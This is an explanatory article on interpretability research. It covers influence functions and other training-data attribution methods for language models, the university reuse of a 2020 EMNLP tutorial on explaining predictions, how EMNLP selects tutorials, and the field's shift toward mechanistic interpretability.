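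The tutorial's other method, representer points, divides the current prediction into contributions from the training examples, rather than estimating what would happen if an example were removed. As Wagner describes it, the method first measures how similar the network's internal representation of the test input is to that of every training example. It then fits a linear model that reproduces the network's output from those similarities. Each training example's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by its similarity to the test input. A negative contribution indicates a similar example with a conflicting label, which should make the model less confident.

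### How well the estimates match retraining

For a model with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries and is too large to invert directly. Koh and Liang approximate H⁻¹·∇L(test) once for each test input, then combine it with the gradient of each training example. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

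Koh and Liang also show how influence functions can find a fault in the training data. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Three of the 24 children in the data had returned, and they deleted 20 of the 21 who had not. The model then made mistakes on many children in the test set. The cause wasn't obvious from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But for one misclassified child, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

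Han, Byron Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tested influence functions on BERT. They removed the 10% of training examples ranked as most supportive of a prediction, retrained the model and measured its confidence. On sentiment, confidence fell by 6.0% on average, compared with 1.7% after they removed random examples. On entailment, it fell by 11.6%, while random removal made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the highest-ranked examples support the prediction as a group, but the experiment removed 1,000 examples at a time and didn't test single ones. It also used only 50 test inputs for sentiment and 30 for entailment.

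Han and colleagues argue that training examples can reveal things that a saliency map can't. Their model correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". One of the training examples that most supported this prediction had "Because you're having fun." as both its premise and its hypothesis. The model seems to have relied at least partly on word overlap between the two sentences. A saliency map scores words one at a time, so it can't directly show such a relation.

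*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), however, lists Basu and colleagues (2020) among several groups that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H can be inverted, but neural networks usually violate both assumptions. The standard fix, damping, adds a constant to the diagonal of H. In the three-number example, adding 1 would lower the predicted rise in test loss from 2 to 1.

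Bae and colleagues replied to the critics in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), that paper showed that repairs such as damping move the estimate away from the effect of removing an example and retraining. Damping in effect penalizes changes to the parameters, so the formula describes a model that stays close to its current state. A model trained from scratch without the example could end up with quite different parameters. Koh and Liang's neural-network test was closer to what the formula describes, because they continued training from the existing parameters after each removal.

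This makes poor agreement with full retraining a less serious problem, but it also weakens the explanation. A developer who asks whether a prediction "came from" an example usually wants to know what the model would have predicted without it. Even full retraining doesn't give a clear answer because, as Sindlinger and colleagues point out, the result also varies with the randomness of training.

### Tracing the output of language models

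Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, approximating H as a combination of much smaller matrices. Sindlinger and colleagues report that the influential passages they found mostly resembled the output in surface features rather than meaning, although larger models seemed to draw on more abstract similarities.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the two main ways researchers now test data attribution methods. In one, they retrain models on random subsets of the data and check whether the scores predict the models' outputs. In the other, they check whether known sources, such as documents that state a fact, rank near the top.

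Attempts to trace facts to training examples have had disappointing results. In a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters (Ruis and others, 2025, cited by Sindlinger and colleagues), documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Chang and others (2025) found that BM25, an ordinary keyword search, was better than their influence method at retrieving text that states a fact. The comparison with BM25 is partly unfair, because a document can state a fact without having much effect on the model.

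To avoid that problem, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without any of the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They examined only cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so the removed sentences had clearly made a difference. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

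For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% did. The figure was at most 51% for words such as "anymore" that need a negative context, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". Keyword search scored 100% on reflexives, presumably because it only had to match the word. For facts, the best influence method reached 35% with one training set and 26% with another. These rankings also used a wrong version of each sentence for comparison, which a developer may not have. Without it, the method did much worse on reflexives and on words that need a negative context.

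Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, the top-ranked sentences were less closely related. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Very short fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", also ranked high, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to how they normalized the scores.

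Some facts may not have identifiable sources. The full Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts under study, and the filtered model failed on only 261 of those, even though the filter removed every sentence it could find that mentioned both things. The remaining text was apparently enough for the model to pick the right answer from a list. As with "mediocre" and "bad", removing one passage may change nothing if others support the same answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* likewise finds that redundancy lowers the performance of attribution methods.

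Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of handling H. The crudest, which leaves H out and compares only gradients, did worst throughout. A version of the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used did best on grammar, and Chang and colleagues' method did best on facts. The models were small and each was trained only once, so the ranking could differ for current systems.

Using influence scores to change a model is a harder test of their accuracy. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language-model training in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effect of removing or reweighting examples. Its own experiments add a third option, rewriting the responses in the influential examples. Changing what the method measures may also help. Sindlinger and colleagues describe work by Kowal and others (2026), who found that the usual loss picks out examples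 related to generic concepts in a prompt, while a measure of the specific trait under study finds the relevant examples more directly.

Sindlinger and colleagues discuss several applications of these scores, including paying writers for their contribution to a model. They warn that errors could lead to unfair compensation and misplaced blame. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about whose data mattered, and ignore negative results from the others.

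## How have EMNLP tutorials been used to teach model explanation?

Wallace and colleagues posted the slides and video from their 2020 tutorial on its web page and invited visitors to reuse the slides. Lecturers at the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Washington reused them.

### Reuse in university courses

A natural language processing course at UT Austin was the first to use the tutorial, and it reached the topic of interpretability within about three weeks of the tutorial. Two of the course's slides credit the tutorial. One shows how LIME highlights words, and the other lists more ways to explain a model.

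Durrett still used both slides in autumn 2023, though he had changed other parts of the lecture. A 2020 slide stated that there were "no positive results" from giving explanations to people who work with a model, and by 2023 he had changed "no" to "few". He had also added the test in which researchers swap "documentary" for "romance" to see whether the model reacts. He asked students what they had seen in attention weights in an earlier assignment, and whether the weights always made sense. He kept the same list of free toolkits: AllenNLP Interpret, Google's LIT and Facebook's Captum.

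Both versions of the lecture use a tiny model to distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, which match what a person would say. The model adds up word weights of −1 for "the", −1 for "movie", +3 for "good" and 0 for "bad". It gives "the movie was good" a score of +1 and "the movie was bad" a score of −2. Highlighting "bad" to explain the second score would seem plausible to most readers, but it would not be faithful, because the negative score comes entirely from "the" and "movie".

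Marasović's 2022 lecture at the University of Washington borrowed more. She describes two of its parts, on gradients and on influential training examples, as "copied & slightly modified" from the tutorial. The lecture has no separate part on LIME, so the two universities used different portions of the tutorial.

Marasović also added material on contrastive questions, which ask why a model gave one answer rather than another. In her example, a model recommends sending a patient home from hospital. If the patient asks why, the answer could mention a headache, dementia and the lack of earlier treatment for cardiovascular problems, but if the patient asks why they are going home rather than being admitted, only the cardiovascular history is relevant.

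In January 2021, Wagner summarized the tutorial as an introduction that people could read without the slides. He raises his own question about whether input reduction, which deletes the least important word at each step, always leads to the shortest possible text. It may not. Suppose "awful" alone is enough for a negative prediction, and so are "not" and "good" together. If the program deletes "awful" first, it ends with two words although one would have been enough.

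### What reuse can and can't show

The credits show that two lecturers thought the slides were worth using, but not whether students learned more than they would have from a different lecture or later explained a real model any better. Wagner's question is better evidence of learning, but it comes from one person who chose to watch four and a half hours of video.

People probably reused the slides more often than the known cases show, since a lecturer can leave out the credit or keep course materials private. The known cases are also not fully independent of the instructors. Marasović was working at the Allen Institute for AI, where Gardner had designed AllenNLP, so she may well have used the material without any public invitation. Citation counts would not measure learning any better, because researchers can cite a tutorial without watching it.

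A more useful test, suggested by the instructors' own advice on evaluating explanations, would be to give two groups of students a model with known faults, teach the class to only one group, and count how many faults each group finds.

### How EMNLP chooses its tutorials

In 2020, EMNLP and three other conferences selected their tutorials together. Aline Villavicencio and Benjamin Van Durme, EMNLP's tutorial chairs that year, describe the process in *The 2020 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing*. A committee of 19 people considered 43 proposals, with three reviews for each, and chose seven for EMNLP.

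The ACL call for EMNLP 2026 gives more detail about what the chairs want. They judge proposals on:

- clarity and preparedness
- whether the topic is new or timely
- the instructors' experience
- the target audience
- open access to the teaching material
- diversity and inclusion

Proposers must explain how they will cover other people's research, because tutorials should not be "self-invited talks". Instructors must submit their slides and a bibliography at least a month before the conference, and the organisers intend to make the materials public. The call also invites instructors to supply material that the audience can use in a classroom, such as an exercise or an assignment. Marasović, who had used a tutorial in this way, was one of EMNLP's two tutorial chairs for 2026.

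The call allows two types of tutorial. Introductory tutorials cover related fields, such as linguistics or human-computer interaction. Cutting-edge tutorials cover recent advances in emerging areas of NLP, which earlier tutorials at EMNLP or its sister conferences must not have addressed. The ACL call for two of those sister conferences in 2026 has the same condition.

This condition may be one reason why the 2020 class, which the chairs had labelled cutting-edge, didn't return in the next three years. That is an inference, and some evidence counts against it. The wording comes from 2026, and earlier calls may have differed. The ACL conference had hosted a tutorial on interpretability only four months before the 2020 class, so if the condition already applied, the chairs must have interpreted "areas" narrowly. The 2026 call also includes a question about where proposers have given the same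 or a similar tutorial before and how many people came, which would make little sense if repeats weren't allowed. A simpler reason may be that anyone who wanted the class could already watch it online.

### What other EMNLP tutorials count as an explanation

EMNLP had no tutorial on explaining predictions in the two years before the 2020 one. The closest in 2018, according to the *Proceedings of the 2018 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2018), was a tutorial on writing research code that drew on the design of AllenNLP. The closest in 2019 was *Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (Chang, Prabhakaran and Ordonez, 2019).

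Later tutorials covered model explanation more directly, but they differed in what counted as an explanation. For example, if a model classified the review "The movie was mediocre, maybe even bad" as negative, an explanation in the 2020 tutorial would be a set of words in the review or a set of training examples.

Chang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Adversarial Examples in Natural Language Processing*, focused more on when predictions would fail, such as whether a model would still call a review negative if someone misspelled "bad". The four instructors included Singh and Robin Jia, and Jia had co-written the study in which an added sentence about Jeff Dean misled a reading model. To show why such failures matter, the instructors described a 2017 case in which Facebook's translation system turned an Arabic "Good morning" into a Hebrew phrase meaning "Attack them". Israeli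 police arrested the man who had written the post and held him for several hours.

The robustness tutorial covered adversarial inputs as a debugging tool, and also certified robustness, a stronger result which guarantees that the model is correct on every allowed change to a given input. A twenty-word sentence with five permitted synonyms for each word has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. That is too many to test one by one, so certification methods prove something about all of them at once. The guarantee rules out any permitted swap breaking the prediction, but it doesn't show which words the model relied on. The instructors expected about 60% of the content to come from other researchers, which is the kind of breadth requested in the 2026 call.

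The related tutorial at EMNLP 2022 was *CausalNLP Tutorial* (Jin, Feder and Zhang, 2022). It covered causal discovery (working out which variables affect which) and causal effect estimation (measuring the size of an effect). Jin and colleagues listed interpretability among the problems these methods could help with. From a causal point of view, "bad" helps explain the negative prediction if changing only that word changes the model's output. Many popular methods don't meet this standard, and Wagner's notes on the 2020 tutorial include the remark that most interpretability methods are not causal.

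Even a correct causal explanation of a prediction may be misleading about the world. An entailment model might predict a contradiction because the hypothesis contains "cat", but the word doesn't make the hypothesis false. Durrett's slides include the same warning that a feature doesn't necessarily cause a label just because a classifier uses it to predict that label.

In 2023, one EMNLP tutorial included visualization as a way to interpret models. Another, *Designing, Evaluating, and Learning from Humans Interacting with NLP Models* (Wu, Yang and Santy, 2023), addressed a problem that the 2020 instructors had left open. It taught researchers how to run usability tests and design interfaces for people who use NLP models but know little about how they work. One of its case studies was about people using a classifier to help them make decisions, a situation in which explanations have so far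 helped only a little.

Valentino and Freitas (2024) used "explanation" differently in *Reasoning with Natural Language Explanations*, to mean a written argument that the model constructs to reach its answer. They set aside twenty minutes of the three-hour tutorial for philosophical background, including several accounts of scientific explanation. In an account from 1948, explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular facts. Other accounts require a description of the causes and mechanisms that produced the event, or a pattern that accounts for many events.

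One argument of the 1948 type for our review is that people who call a film bad usually dislike it, and this reviewer says the film may be bad, so the review is probably negative. The first step is general knowledge that isn't in the review. Valentino and Freitas call tasks that need such outside knowledge abstractive. In extractive tasks, the text contains all the evidence.

They also covered ways to check these arguments. In one approach, a language model writes the explanation and a theorem prover, a program that checks logical steps, tests whether the conclusion follows. This is an advantage over saliency maps, which can't be checked for logical validity. But a model that based its prediction only on the word "bad" could write the same valid argument afterwards. Valentino and Freitas therefore list faithfulness among the remaining problems with explanations written by large language models.

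Both instructors returned in 2025 to teach *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Processing* (EMNLP, 2025) with Danilo Silva de Carvalho. Neuro-symbolic systems combine a language model with symbolic methods, such as formal logic, whose steps people can inspect. The aim is both to interpret existing models and to build systems that are easier to interpret and control. *Machine Reasoning* (Duan, Tang and Zhou, 2020), a similar tutorial held on the same day as the 2020 class, covered building interpretable systems that draw conclusions from facts and prior knowledge.

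The neuro-symbolic tutorial was one of seven in the *Proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025). The other six covered speech, programming, running language models efficiently, training them to follow instructions, adding new languages, and updating models over time. EMNLP therefore had no tutorial that year devoted mainly to explaining individual predictions.

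Other conferences filled some of the gap. Valentino and Freitas list *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations* (2022), whose instructors included Shi Feng from the input reduction study, and *Explanation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024). Both tutorials were at an ACL sister conference, so under the 2026 condition they would also make it harder to propose a cutting-edge tutorial on explanation at EMNLP.

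### The move towards model internals

For probing, the 2020 EMNLP instructors referred their audience to *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP* (Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick, 2020), an ACL tutorial from that July. Belinkov and colleagues taught probing, test suites and interactive visualizations, and discussed the shortcomings of current methods. They focused on what a model has learned in general rather than why it made a particular prediction.

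Some newer tutorials cover mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find out how a model computes its output. In 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models*, an introduction with a roadmap for beginners. In March 2026, Chen, Heuss and Eickhoff (2026) taught *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability* at ECIR, a European conference on information retrieval, the field behind search engines. They considered mechanistic interpretability largely unexplored in that field.

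Chen and colleagues covered four groups of methods. Vocabulary projections translate a model's intermediate numbers into the words they favour. Circuit analysis looks for the parts of a network that together carry out a task, and feature analysis looks for patterns in its internal numbers that correspond to concepts. Steering changes those numbers to alter the model's behaviour. The practical session was on activation patching, a technique for circuit analysis. With a sentiment model, it could work like this:

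1. Run the model on "The movie was good" and save its internal numbers.
2. Run it on "The movie was bad", but at one place in the network, replace the numbers with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the prediction moves from negative towards positive.

If activation patching changes the prediction, the numbers it replaced affect the output, which probing can't show. But activation patching can fail in the same way as leave-one-out. If two parts of the network carry the same information, replacing the numbers in one of them may change nothing.

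NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, had a 2025 tutorial that treated these approaches as branches of one subject. NeurIPS's *Explain AI Models* distinguished feature attribution, which deals with inputs, data attribution, which deals with training examples, and component attribution, which deals with parts of the model. The instructors argued that the three research communities differ more in perspective than in technique, since all of them use perturbations, gradients and local linear approximations. The methods described so far fit this scheme well:

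| What one studies | Change it and observe | Estimate the effect with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the input | Leave-one-out | Gradient saliency maps |
| Training examples | Remove and retrain | Influence functions |
| Parts of the model | Activation patching | Gradient estimates of patching |

The 2020 class taught the topics in the first two rows. That material is still useful preparation for the newer topic in the third row, because a student who understood why a gradient can miss the joint effect of two words would already know one of its main difficulties.

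Three tutorials at three conferences are thin evidence of a trend, especially as their audiences differ.

### A workshop for checking earlier results

EMNLP also hosts BlackboxNLP, a workshop where researchers present new papers on analysing and interpreting language models. It has taken place every year since 2018, at EMNLP except in 2019, when it was at ACL. The ninth edition is scheduled for 28 October in Budapest (BlackboxNLP, 2026). Belinkov, who co-taught the 2020 ACL tutorial, is one of its organisers.

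For 2026, the BlackboxNLP organisers added a special track for papers that try to reproduce established results. They were worried by recent findings that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, a weakness that Adebayo and colleagues found in some image saliency maps in 2018. The organisers also mentioned "interpretability illusions" in studies of BERT and GPT-2, where an interesting result may hold only for a particular dataset or model. They encouraged authors to include controls such as random baselines, report effect sizes, and repeat experiments on other models and datasets.

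They created the track partly because such papers are usually hard to publish. Tutorials have a similar problem, because a cutting-edge tutorial must cover a new area, where other researchers have had the least time to check the results. For example, a lecturer who taught attention maps as explanations in 2018 would have had to revise the lecture a year later because of the attention dispute, and perhaps again after the reply to the critics.
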